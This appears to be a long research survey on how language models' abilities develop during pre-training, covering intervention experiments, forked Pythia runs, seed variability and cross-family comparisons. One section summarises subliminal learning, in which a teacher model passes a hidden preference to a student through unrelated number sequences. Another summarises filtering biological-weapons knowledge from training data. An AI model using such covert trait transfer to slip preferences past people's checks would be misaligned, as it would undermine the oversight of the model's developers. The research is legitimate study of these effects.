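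As BERT trains, some of its attention heads come to focus on words that are grammatically related to the current one, such as the object of a verb. In one study's ordinary training runs, this grammatical attention appeared abruptly during a steep drop in the loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, and accuracy on grammar tests rose shortly afterwards. This sequence suggests that grammatical attention makes the improvement on grammar tests possible, but a common cause could also produce the same sequence.

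The team therefore added a term to the training loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention between grammatically related words

A positive λ penalises this attention, and a negative λ rewards it. The team trained models with three seeds for each setting and compared them after 100,000 steps. The grammar score is a model's accuracy at telling correct sentences from incorrect ones, where guessing would score 0.50. The other score is an average over language-understanding tasks, for which the team trained each model further.

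| Grammatical attention | Loss | Language understanding | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed until step 3,000 | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

When grammatical attention was suppressed throughout training, the sudden improvement in grammar did not occur. Chen and colleagues conclude that this attention is necessary for complex grammar, but the scores support a weaker claim, because models without it still reached 0.67 and so learned a good deal of grammar in some other way. Encouraging the attention also did not lead to better grammar than leaving it alone.

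Briefly suppressing grammatical attention with a penalty slightly improved the loss, but the advantage faded with longer training. The paper argues that grammatical attention competes with another useful strategy, which emerges at around step 6,000 when the penalty is on. Removing the penalty while that strategy was emerging produced the worst models. Removing it much later left the models unable to develop grammatical attention in the usual abrupt way. The effect of an intervention can therefore depend heavily on its timing, so an experiment at one point in training may not show what the same intervention would do at another.

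The experiment does not prove that the specialised heads themselves matter. The penalty also discourages a model from attending to related words at all, and those words are often the most informative, so the lost information could explain the lower grammar scores. Penalising attention to other nearby words, matched for distance, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

Aoyama and Wilcox followed up their result on reading times by using a similar penalty to suppress specialised heads during training. This reduced the later decline in fit to human readers, which is much better evidence of cause than the matching timing. According to Aoyama and Wilcox, forming these heads changes what the model learns afterwards. The heads may therefore not harm the fit directly, which would explain the mixed ablation results.

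### Forking a run

A forked run starts from a saved checkpoint of the original run and changes one factor. The two runs share everything the model learned up to that checkpoint, so any later difference between them must come from the change or from the restart.

Biderman and colleagues used this design to study gender bias. They took checkpoints of four deduplicated Pythia models (70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B), with their optimizer states, from 21 billion tokens before the end of training (the last 7% of the run, or about 10,000 steps). They then resumed training on the same text in the same order, but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. For the 1.4B model, they also did this over the last 63 billion tokens, or 21% of training.

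WinoBias measures bias by which pronoun a model chooses for a person with a given occupation. CrowS-Pairs compares the probabilities a model assigns to a stereotyped sentence and a less stereotyped version of it. On WinoBias, every fork chose the stereotyped pronoun less often than the original model, and the 6.9B model went from favouring stereotyped pronouns to favouring anti-stereotyped ones. Bias on CrowS-Pairs also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which initially had more bias. General performance at predicting text changed little.

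Comparing two models trained on different corpora would have shown this less clearly, because the corpora would differ in far more than their pronouns. Still, the swap may have changed something other than the link between occupations and gender. A model that learned to prefer "she" regardless of occupation would score as less stereotyped on sentences about carpenters and more stereotyped on sentences about nurses. Separate results for stereotypically male and stereotypically female occupations would show whether this happened. Restarting training on the original text as well would show how much the restart itself contributed.

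These forks are also weak evidence of how the bias arose. They show that text near the end of training can change the bias, but not that earlier text created it in the same way. The timing of a fork matters because models become more settled as training goes on. Barez and colleagues describe experiments that restarted networks from the same checkpoint with different random noise. Forks from early checkpoints could end up in separate regions of low loss, while forks from later ones usually ended in the same region, meaning the loss stayed low along a straight line between their weights. In other experiments, poor data early in training caused permanent damage, but the same data later did not. A factor that has no effect in a late fork may therefore still have mattered earlier.

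### Retraining on altered data

Training a model from scratch with the change in place avoids this limit, because the change can then affect every stage of training. The readout learning-rate experiment did this by changing one setting in a tiny model. Retraining a large model on altered data is expensive, and Barez and colleagues found few examples at a realistic scale.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would lack knowledge related to biological weapons if its training data did not contain it. They trained several models with the Pythia-6.9B architecture on 550 billion tokens each, using newer data than Pythia's. The last 50 billion tokens were a mid-training stage with more scientific and instructional text. One model trained on all the data. For another, a strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword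 list, about 8% of documents in the main stage and 9% in mid-training. A third model used the same filter in the main stage but a weaker one in mid-training, where a classifier checked the flagged documents and allowed some to stay.

The filtered models repeated a little of their remaining data so that all models trained on the same number of tokens. The team then tested them on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Some of these questions are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest of the four options gives 46% accuracy, so the team built stricter versions of the test. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models scored at about chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

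Low scores alone cannot show that a model never learned something, since the model may have knowledge it doesn't express. O'Brien and colleagues therefore compared the filtered models with models trained on all the data and then treated to suppress the topic. After further training on unrelated Wikipedia text, the suppression quickly failed, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. The filtered models also strongly resisted relearning the topic during 10,000 steps of training on relevant scientific papers. This is good evidence that filtering stopped the knowledge from forming. The filtered models could still use such knowledge, since they could answer questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer.

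The experiment shows the combined effect of the removed documents, but not which of them mattered or when the unfiltered model learned from them. The filters were deliberately broad, so they also removed some harmless biology, and the filtered models trained on more of other text in place of everything removed. Removing data can also affect what a model learns from the rest. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which deleting some people's personal information made a model memorise more of the information that remained. Measuring how much the results vary by chance would also require several seeds for each data condition, which the smaller DataDecide models have.

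### Combining different checkpoints

Some abilities need two models, so researchers can use a different checkpoint for each. Tang and colleagues did this for subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's preference from data that seems unrelated to that preference. They trained a teacher to favour an animal, such as the bear, and had it generate number sequences. They then trained a student on those sequences and measured how much more probability it gave to the animal than a control student did.

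When the teacher and student came from the same Pythia-160M checkpoint, transfer of the teacher's animal preference was weak for much of training and then rose sharply. It is unclear from this timing alone whether early teachers failed to pass the preference on or early students failed to pick it up. Even the early teachers had learned the preference, since they almost always favoured the animal.

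The team therefore tried all pairs of 13 checkpoints between steps 75,000 and 143,000. The results followed a simple rule closely:

transfer ≈ strength of the teacher's checkpoint × strength of the student's checkpoint

Multiplying the teacher's strength by the student's, with a correction for how close together the two checkpoints were, explained 95–98% of the variation in thirteen grids of transfer between checkpoints. It also explained 90–97% of the variation in pairs left out of the fit. Suppose a checkpoint has a strength of 0.8 as a teacher but 0.1 as a student, and the finished model has 0.9 in both roles. Transfer within the early checkpoint is only 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. From the early checkpoint to the finished model it is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and in the other direction it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The real checkpoint at step 85,000 was also a better teacher than student.

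In a second set of grids, which covered earlier checkpoints, the students wrote their own text and learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each next token. Teachers from step 2,000 passed a preference to late students in all 33 grids, but students from step 2,000 learned almost nothing from late teachers. In three grids that also included step 1,000, teachers from that step had almost no effect. The ability to pass on a preference therefore seems to appear between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the ability to acquire one between steps 2,000 and 4,000. Tests that took the teacher and student from the same checkpoint would mostly have shown only that transfer worked by step 4,000.

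The evidence for the student's later start is stronger than that for the teacher's earlier one. All three grids that include step 1,000 used Pythia-160M as the student. In this version of the experiment, the early teachers were also still poor at learning the preference themselves, which may explain their weak effect without any problem in passing it on. The grids show which role limits transfer, but not what changed inside the model. An early student may fail simply because it responds poorly to this kind of further training. The strength of transfer could also differ between traits, and most of the detailed results concern animal preferences in one small model.

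Researchers can also combine parts of two checkpoints in one model. Dahiya and Blondin did this to study how Pythia stops preferring the repeated name. In the finished models, one attention head causes much of the drop in that name's score. In Pythia-160M, this head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of the name at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000. Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's final weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged.

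| Model | Score difference before | Score difference after | Share of the total improvement during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.75 | +0.85 | 35% |
| 410M | −0.70 | +1.88 | 68% |
| 1B | −0.54 | +0.98 | 41% |

The change in this head is therefore enough to reverse the early preference on average, but not to match the finished model. This result goes further than ablation because it shows that the change would have helped when the model was failing. It doesn't show that the model recovered mainly through this head, since other parts changed during the same steps. It also doesn't explain why the model learns to copy the repeated name before it learns to suppress it. Suppression may become useful only once the model has started copying, or the training text may favour that order. Dahiya and Blondin write that to decide between these explanations, researchers would have to change the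 data or intervene during training to alter how copying develops, and then measure the effect on suppression.

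## How much of a training run is due to chance?

A result from a single training run may be an accident of that run, because a new random seed or even rounding differences can change the outcome. In small models that have been trained more than once, the timing and broad order of developments mostly stay the same, but individual attention heads and answers often differ.

### Count runs, not checkpoints

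The 154 checkpoints of a Pythia model come from one training run, and each inherits almost everything from the one before. Suppose one model scores higher than another at 120 of their last 140 checkpoints. A lucky start could explain this, because a model that leads at one checkpoint usually still leads at the next. The 120 comparisons therefore don't show whether the first model would usually score higher if both were retrained from different random starts.

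More checkpoints date a change more precisely within a run, but only more runs show how much the date varies. Here are invented onsets of one ability in five runs:

| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset (step) | 3,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 |

The mean onset is step 5,000 and the standard deviation is about 2,350 steps, so the standard error of the mean is 2,350/√5, or about 1,050. With five runs, a 95% confidence interval for the mean extends 2.78 standard errors to each side, from about step 2,100 to step 7,900. The onset in a sixth run could plausibly fall anywhere up to about step 12,100. Both ranges are rough because they assume that onsets follow a bell curve. A researcher who had only seed 2 would correctly date that run's onset to between steps 3,000 and 4,000, but could not estimate how much onsets vary between runs.

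Comparisons between two groups also need several runs in each. Suppose an ability appears earlier in all three runs on one corpus than in any of three runs on another. Even if the corpora made no difference, one group would come entirely before the other 10% of the time, because this happens in 2 of the 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three. With five runs in each group, the figure is 0.8%. DataDecide has three seeds per corpus, so it gives only weak evidence for a difference between any two of its corpora.

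### Ten runs at each size

Van der Wal and colleagues compared the performance, language representations and weight statistics of the 50 PolyPythias runs, ten at each of five model sizes.

On eight multiple-choice tests, runs of the same size had similar accuracy, which improved most after step 1,000. Their individual answers differed much more. The team measured agreement between runs with Cohen's κ, which corrects for matches that occur by chance:

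κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On two science tests, agreement between runs (κ) peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. With four options and evenly spread answers, two runs would agree on 25% of questions by chance, so a κ of 0.5 means they give the same answer to only about 62%. The team suspects that agreement peaked early because all the models began by choosing the same wrong answers.

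Results on tests of gender bias varied widely between seeds. The team attributes this more to unreliable tests than to real differences in bias. The variation matters for experiments such as the pronoun swap in Pythia, which had one fork per condition.

To study linguistic representations, the team trained probes on seven tasks, including parts of speech, grammatical relations and sentiment. It penalised complex probes because they can succeed even on an untrained network. The scores began to rise around step 1,000 and mostly levelled off by step 10,000, with similar curves across seeds. The directions that the probes used changed fastest around step 2,000, and the rate of change roughly followed the learning rate. The shared learning-rate schedule may therefore explain some of the similarity in timing across seeds.

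The team looked for training phases without choosing an ability in advance. It described each checkpoint by 14 statistics of the weights, such as their average size and variance, and fitted a hidden Markov model to them. In this model, every checkpoint belongs to one of a few hidden states, each with its own typical statistics and its own probabilities of being followed by each of the others. With five states, all but two runs passed through the states in a simple sequence. The table gives the average step at which each change of state occurred and its spread across seeds, in thousands of steps. The 410M row leaves out those two runs.

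| Size | First change | Second change | Third change | Fourth change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 31M | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70M | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
| 160M | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410M | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

The phases are very consistent up to 160M parameters. At 410M, the timing of the first three changes varies by more than 20,000 steps, and the team doesn't explain why.

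These states describe the weights and may not correspond to abilities. The first change comes much later on average at 410M than at 160M, although induction heads form near step 1,000 at both sizes. The team also tried to predict each run's final accuracy from the time it spent in each state. At 410M this explained 99% of the variation, largely because two runs had failed. At the other sizes it explained between 3% and 75%. This is weak evidence, because with five states and ten runs, random numbers would explain about 44% on average.

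### Two runs that went wrong

The two exceptions are the 410M runs with seeds 3 and 4. Both had sudden spikes in the loss, and their accuracy fell more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Long before their test scores dropped, their weights had started to behave unusually. Both runs entered one state earlier than usual, never made the usual move to the next, and later returned to an earlier one.

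*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found that the final predictions of the same two runs were unusually far from those of the others. The paper also left out three checkpoints of other 410M runs because the files were missing.

Having several signs of failure is useful because a cut-off of two standard deviations can miss bad runs. The bad runs themselves increase the standard deviation. If eight of ten runs had the same score and the other two shared a lower score, each bad run would be only 1.9 standard deviations below the mean.

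Ten runs are also too few to estimate precisely how often training fails at this size. With two failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. Researchers who leave out failed runs should choose the exclusion rule before they look at the result they care about, and report that result with and without those runs.

### Do runs converge on the same predictions?

Two runs can have the same loss and still predict different words. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far apart runs are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

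divergence = sum over tokens of p × ln(p / q)

Here p and q are the probabilities that two runs give to the same token. The divergence is zero if the runs agree exactly. The team compared five seeds at each PolyPythias size on 4,662 tokens of text.

Until about step 16, every run gave all tokens nearly the same probability. The runs then became more alike up to step 256, as they learned how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they diverged sharply, even though each was getting better at predicting text. The models were starting to use context, and each did so differently. After step 2,000, around the time that in-context learning improved, the runs slowly converged again. Runs of larger models converged faster, while those of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

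The runs went through these phases at similar steps. By the end of training, they agreed closely on frequent words and on function words such as "the", but differed more on rare words than they had before training. The 410M group includes the failed seed 3, so normal runs of that size may agree more than these results suggest.

### Do initial weights or data order matter more?

The patterns that Nishida and colleagues found in their study of training data were also mostly stable across seeds. They measured how much each update moves a model towards its final weights:

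contribution = (distance before the update)² − (distance after it)²

An update that reduces the distance from 10 to 9.9 contributes the drop in squared distance, 100 − 98.01 = 1.99. The team estimated each example's share of this contribution and compared 26 subject areas. They used 18 models: six sizes of deduplicated Pythia, three main PolyPythias runs at 160M and three at 410M, and three weight-seed and three data-seed models at 160M.

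In Pythia-1.4B, literature texts were relatively more helpful early in training, and science and computing texts were relatively more helpful later. Among the main PolyPythias runs, patterns were similar within each model size, except for the failed 410M seed 3, but differed more between the two sizes. During training, science and computing texts became more common among the least helpful examples at 160M and less common at 410M.

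The data-seed models varied slightly more than the weight-seed models, mainly in one run, but the labelling error described earlier means this difference can't show that data order matters more.

Tang and colleagues provide a better comparison, and they retrained models themselves where the published ones were unsuitable. In their number-sequence experiments on subliminal learning, they counted a student model as a success if it gave the teacher's favoured animal a higher probability than every control student did.

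| What teacher and student share | Successful students | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

For this behaviour in Pythia, shared initial weights matter more than a shared data order. This may not hold for other models. Among DataDecide models, 37% of students succeeded when they shared only their initial weights with the teacher, compared with 48% when they shared only the corpus.

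As a control, the team retrained Pythia-160M with the original initial weights, data order and software version, but on 8 GPUs instead of 32, which changes the rounding. Preferences passed between this copy and the original only about as well as between models trained with different data orders. By this measure, rounding differences that accumulated over a full run had about as much effect as a new data order. An experiment on data order therefore needs a rerun with nothing deliberately changed, to measure how much the results vary without a new data order.

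### How a tiny change grows

In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (November 2026), Liu, Xie and colleagues measured how quickly such small differences grow. They trained a 77-million-parameter model for 5,000 steps, copied it at selected checkpoints, and made a random change to each copy's weights equal to one hundred-thousandth of their overall size. They then continued training both versions on the same batches.

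When the team did this at step 2,000 and trained for 200 more steps, the two versions differed on 35.7% of their top predictions and 16.2% of benchmark answers. Only 0.8% of the texts they generated were identical. Their losses, however, differed by less than 0.06. On 200 questions about everyday physics, the two versions gave different answers to 28, but both scored 56.0%.

This is possible because some predictions are nearly tied. If a model gives "a" a probability of 0.301 and "the" 0.299, a tiny change can swap the two probabilities. The model's top prediction is then different, but the loss on that token changes by only about 0.007. In generated text, one changed word also alters the context for every later word.

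The same small change at step 4,000 altered none of the 200 answers. The team found a similar contrast in three training runs with different seeds. The distances below measure how much the two versions' next weight updates differ after 200 steps. A distance of 1 means the difference is as long as a whole update.

| Training run | Sensitive checkpoint | Distance | Stable checkpoint | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
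| 1 | Step 2,000 | 0.960 | Step 4,000 | 0.039 |
| 2 | Step 1,500 | 0.957 | Step 5,000 | 0.021 |
| 3 | Step 3,500 | 0.236 | Step 5,000 | 0.022 |

The contrast appeared in every run, but its timing and strength varied. Much of the contrast may come from the learning rate, which the team's schedule set at about 87% of its peak at step 2,000 and 23% at step 4,000. Across ten checkpoints of the first run, the learning rate had a correlation of 0.98 with the final distance, compared with 0.64 for the team's own sensitivity score. Ten checkpoints from a single run can't establish a general rule, but the simplest explanation is that small differences grow faster when the training updates are larger.

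The effect was much smaller in OLMo 2 1B. After 200 steps, an average of 2.3% of top predictions differed, and about a third of the generated texts were no longer identical. This does not show that larger models are more stable, because the 1B training continued from an already trained model, with a peak learning rate one-fortieth of the small model's. The 2.3% is also an average over several conditions, while the 35.7% comes from a particularly sensitive checkpoint.

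### Why a forked run needs its optimizer state

A model's next update depends not only on its weights and the next batch but also on Adam's two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m = β₁ × old m + (1 − β₁) × g

v = β₂ × old v + (1 − β₂) × g²

Adam then moves the weight in the direction opposite to m, by an amount proportional to m/√v. Suppose two copies of a model have the same weight and the same current gradient of 1, but the old m is 1 in one copy and −1 in the other. With the usual β₁ of 0.9, the new values of m are 1.0 and −0.8, so the weight moves in opposite directions in the two copies.

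Liu and colleagues also made small changes to m or v without changing the weights. After 200 steps, the average distance between updates was 0.51 for changes to m and 0.53 for changes to v, about the same as the 0.51 for changes to the weights. Restarting from a weights-only file loses both m and v, which is a far larger change.

Even with the full optimizer state, one control fork may not be enough. A fork trained on altered text might answer 5% of questions differently from its control, but two controls could differ from each other by more than that. Running several control forks, each with a tiny random change, would show how much variation to expect from chance. This matters most for claims about single answers or generated texts, and less for average loss or accuracy, which barely changed in these experiments.

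### Do the same attention heads form?

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small models up to 50 times per design. They compared attention heads by their attention on 100 prompts. For each head, they found the most similar head in the same layer of each other run, then averaged the similarity of these matches. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was about 1.0 in layer 1 but 0.70 in layer 5.

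Attention heads in the middle layers were the least stable across runs, and this was more pronounced in deeper models. The hidden states as a whole were more stable than the heads. In the deeper layers, unstable heads tended to matter more to the model than other heads in the same layer, so they are not just noise. Stronger control of weight growth during training made heads more similar across runs, so the amount of variation depends partly on how the model is trained.

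A similarity of 0.70 probably overstates the agreement. The method picks the best match among several heads, and all attention patterns are partly alike because no head can attend to later tokens. Similarity also fell as prompts got longer. Bali and colleagues compared only finished models, most of them trained on just 2 billion tokens, so their study doesn't show when the runs diverged.

There is less evidence on how the timing of particular heads varies across seeds. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked previous-token attention heads across several runs at each of four Pythia sizes. These heads formed earlier and became stronger in larger models. Repeating runs at each size lets researchers compare the differences between sizes with the differences between seeds.

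A finding that induction heads form near step 1,000 in Pythia is therefore much more likely to hold in a new run than a finding about one particular head. For example, the short-lived name mover head in layer 4 of Pythia-160M may have no counterpart in a run with another seed. The method it helped carry out may still recur, which researchers could test by repeating the circuit analysis on the other 160M runs. For models above 410M parameters, no public suite has enough repeated runs to show whether even the timing is stable.

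## What can be concluded when model families differ in data and training recipe?

Repeated runs of one Pythia model use the same corpus and training recipe, whereas a Pythia model and an OLMo 2 model differ in text, tokenizer, architecture, batch size and learning-rate schedule. Any of these differences could explain why an ability appears earlier in one than in the other. For this reason, *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) considers existing models a poor guide to the effect of training data. Agreement between the models is more informative, because it holds despite these differences. But it can also come from something the models have in common, or from the way researchers compare them.

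### How each difference could shift a date

| Difference | Possible effect on when an ability or circuit appears |
|---|---|
| Corpus mixture | More practice at a task, such as reading code, could bring the ability forward. |
| Repeated data | A second pass over the same text adds to the token count but offers little new material, and it favours memorisation. |
| Tokenizer | It determines how many pieces a word or number has, which changes how hard some tasks are and how much text a billion tokens covers. |
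| Architecture | It can rule a circuit out, as one-layer transformers rule out ordinary induction heads, or make it easier to form. |
| Batch size | It changes how many updates the model gets from the same amount of text. |
| Warmup and decay | They set how far the weights move at each step, so a score can improve because the rate falls. |
| Mid-training | It changes the data and usually the learning rate together. |
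| Precision | Rounding can erase very small updates or make training unstable. |

Researchers have isolated few of these effects. Merrill (2024) describes a typical unexplained disagreement in *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*. The average size of the weights in an OLMo 7B model fell throughout pre-training, whereas Merrill and colleagues had earlier seen the weights of T5, a Google model, grow. Merrill lists weight decay, the learning-rate schedule, the optimizer and model size as possible reasons, but we can't tell how much each contributed by comparing only two models.

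Architecture is easier to isolate. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained models with Pythia's transformer architecture, Mamba and RWKV, using the same tokenizer and the same text in the same order. Mamba and RWKV have no attention heads and instead carry a running summary of the text so far. Each architecture was trained with six seeds for 4,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens. The team compared the log-probabilities that the models gave to tens of thousands of words in sentences absent from the training data. From step 80 onward, the correlation between models was at least 0.93, even across architectures.

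All three kinds also went through the same phases. Their predictions first came to resemble the overall frequency of each word, then its frequency after the preceding word, then its frequency after longer and longer sequences. Each resemblance peaked, then weakened as the next one grew. Pythia models trained on the Pile and GPT-2 models trained on a different web corpus followed the same order.

This is strong evidence that the order does not depend on attention or on one corpus, but it is not evidence that the models share a circuit, since Mamba and RWKV cannot contain the usual kind of induction heads. The order may also follow from the task. Any system that learns from examples encounters a single word far more often than a particular five-word sequence, so it can estimate the word's frequency sooner.

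### Steps, tokens, share of the run or loss?

Researchers need a common time axis to compare when two models learned something. In OLMo 2, 10,000 training steps cover 21 billion tokens for the 1B model and 42 billion for the 7B. If an ability appears at step 100,000 in the 1B model and step 60,000 in the 7B, the 7B model learned it first by step count, but the 1B model learned it first by token count, after 210 billion tokens compared with 252 billion.

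The same reversal appears in real training runs. Aoyama and colleagues found that with larger batches, induction heads formed after fewer steps but more tokens. They plotted the results against both steps and tokens to make sure the shift was not just a product of how they measured training.

| Time axis | What it makes equal | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | The number of updates | Larger batches provide more text per update. |
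| Tokens | The approximate amount of text | Tokenizers differ, and the models may be at different points in their learning-rate schedules. |
| Share of the run | The approximate position in the schedule, if the schedules have the same shape | The same share of a longer run covers more text. |
| Equal loss | How well the models predict text | Losses are comparable only on the same text and in the same units. |

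Comparing models at the same token count can pair checkpoints from very different stages of training. After 300 billion tokens, a Pythia model has finished training and its learning rate has fallen to a tenth of its peak, while OLMo 2 1B has completed only 7.5% of its main stage. The Pythia model has settled by then, but OLMo 2 1B is still changing quickly. Comparing models at the same share of their runs instead pairs checkpoints trained on very different amounts of data. Induction heads form about 0.7% of the way through a Pythia run, at 2.1 billion tokens, but 0.7% of OLMo 2 1B's main stage is 28 billion tokens.

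Comparing models at equal loss avoids some of this, provided that researchers test both models on the same text and divide the total loss by the text's length in characters or bytes. If one tokenizer averages four characters per token and another five, losses of 2.4 and 3.0 per token both come to 0.6 per character. The method is unsuitable for studying when an ability emerges if the ability itself noticeably lowers the loss, because matching two models by loss would then partly match them by that ability.

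Some differences are large enough that the choice of how to measure training progress hardly matters. In Gao and Gao's tests, OLMo 2 7B was already withholding labels by step 10,000, while the 1B model began only after step 150,000. The 7B model was earlier whether progress is measured in steps, tokens or share of the run.

### Do different models learn in the same order?

Researchers can compare the order in which each model learns its abilities without aligning training timelines between models. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu et al., April 2026), the broadest study of this kind, proposes that pre-training follows an "implicit curriculum", a stable order in which models learn simple skills before the combinations that depend on them.

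The main comparison covers ten models: OLMo 2 at 1B, 7B and 13B, OLMo 3 7B, the 7B models Amber and Crystal, and four Pythia models from 410M to 12B. The team sampled about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of training, or from the whole run for Pythia.

Each model had to complete 91 tasks from examples in the prompt, and only an exact answer counted. Fifty-three were simple, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running", naming a country's capital or translating "hola". The other 38 were composites that chain simple operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING" or translating "hola" and spelling the result backwards ("olleh").

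The onset of a task was the first checkpoint with an accuracy above 80%. Tasks that a model never learned shared last place. The team ranked the tasks by onset in each model and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which for n tasks without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

If two models learn four tasks in the same order except for one swapped pair of neighbours, their Spearman rank correlation ρ is 0.8. Across the 45 pairs of models, ρ ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with an average of 0.81. The broad order is clearly similar across models, but the exact sequence differs. With 91 tasks and no ties, a correlation of 0.81 means that a task's rank typically differs by about 16 places between two models.

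Copying and simple pronoun resolution came early, followed by changing letter case, then word forms such as plurals, and then translation. Multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came late, if at all. In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task appeared no earlier than its components. It preceded one of them in 19 cases and both in 3, all of which involved giving a first letter. A model may be able to give the first letter of a translation before it can produce the whole word. A composite task that appears at the same checkpoint as its components counts as consistent with the expected order, so widely spaced checkpoints make that order easier to satisfy.

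The team also looked for this order in the models' internal activations. For each task, it averaged hidden states or attention-head outputs from prompts that the model answered correctly. Tasks with similar averages tended to have similar learning curves, so the team could estimate a composite task's curve from the curves of other tasks, weighted by similarity. These estimates explained 68–84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. When the team used only simple tasks, the typical error grew by 13.5 percentage points. Composites therefore share something in how they develop that their components do not explain.

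### What could produce the agreement?

**The onset rule matters a great deal.** Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with nine of the models and four other rules:

| Onset rule | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy above 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy above 80% at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Half of the model's own best accuracy | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
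| 80% of the model's own best accuracy | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

The team argues that rules based on a model's own best score are misleading for weak models. If a model's accuracy on a task peaks at 10%, it reaches half of its best score at 5%, when it can't really do the task. That is a good reason to prefer a fixed threshold.

But a fixed threshold can also exaggerate agreement, because the tasks a model never learns all tie for last place. Suppose two models each learn the same five of ten tasks, but in exactly opposite orders. With the other five tied for last, their correlation is still 0.72. The models in this study usually scored zero throughout training on the roughly one dozen composites that involve spelling a word backwards, so some of the agreement probably comes from such ties. Recalculating each pair's correlation using only the tasks that both models learned would show how much.

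Task difficulty could explain much of the remaining agreement between model families in the order they learn skills. Copying a string from the prompt takes less computation than three steps of arithmetic in any of these models. A shared order from easy to hard would still be a real regularity, useful for checking whether a new run is on course, but it would not show that the later skills were built from the earlier ones.

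The models also learned from similar text, since all of their corpora contain large amounts of English web text, as well as code and academic writing. If plurals are more common than translations in such text, every model will tend to learn them first. To test this, researchers would have to train models on corpora in which they had changed how often each kind of example occurs.

Size seems to matter at least as much as family. The order in OLMo 2 1B had a correlation of 0.92 with the order in Pythia-1.4B, but only 0.72 with the order in OLMo 2 13B, a model from its own family. The order in OLMo 2 7B correlated most strongly with those in OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 7B, at 0.93 each. Comparing a small model from one family with a large one from another therefore mixes the effects of size and family.

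The ten models include Pythia-2.8B, whose published checkpoints have the faults described earlier. Leaving it out changes the average only from 0.81 to 0.82, so those faults, at least, do not explain the result.

The 45 pairs are also much weaker evidence than 45 separate experiments, since they come from ten models by three developers. Holmström and colleagues faced the same problem with 21 models from five families, which they consider closer to five independent cases. They tested whether models whose languages share representations are better at applying what they learn in English to other languages. One measure of sharing had a correlation of 0.84 with this ability. But when they randomly shuffled the ability scores within each family, the correlation was at least as high 40% of the time, so the relationship came from differences between families, which also differ in data and architecture.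 Another measure, with a correlation of 0.90, passed the same test (p = 0.014).

### Is the difference between Amber and Crystal due to code?

Amber and the more code-heavy Crystal look like a natural experiment on data, because they have the same size and the same developer. But their recipes differ in several other ways:

- **Architecture.** Crystal uses a different method of keeping activations at a stable scale, and encodes token positions in only part of each attention head.
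- **Optimisation.** Crystal follows a different rule for setting its initial weights and learning rates.
- **Data stages.** Amber trained on one mixture throughout. Crystal had three stages, the first mostly ordinary text and the second with a large share of code.
- **Repetition.** Crystal went through its main code collection twice.
- **Hardware.** LLM360 trained Amber on Nvidia chips and Crystal on Cerebras chips, which round differently.

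Crystal's data mixture first changed after about 345 billion tokens, well within the period that Liu and colleagues studied. If an ability appears in Crystal at 400 billion tokens, its timing could be due to the code, the change of stage or any of the other differences from Amber. The two corpora also overlap, since Amber's contains a good deal of the same code.

The order differed little between Amber and Crystal in this study. Their correlation was 0.87, above the average, and Crystal's correlations with OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B were even higher, at 0.92 each. This doesn't prove that code has no effect on the order. If extra code brought arithmetic forward and the learning-rate schedule delayed it, the two effects could cancel out.

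### Mid-training changes two things at once

Checkpoints from one run share an architecture and tokenizer, but several training conditions can still change at once between them. When OLMo 2 1B enters mid-training, it switches to a new data mixture, and its learning rate falls steadily to zero over the next 50 billion tokens.

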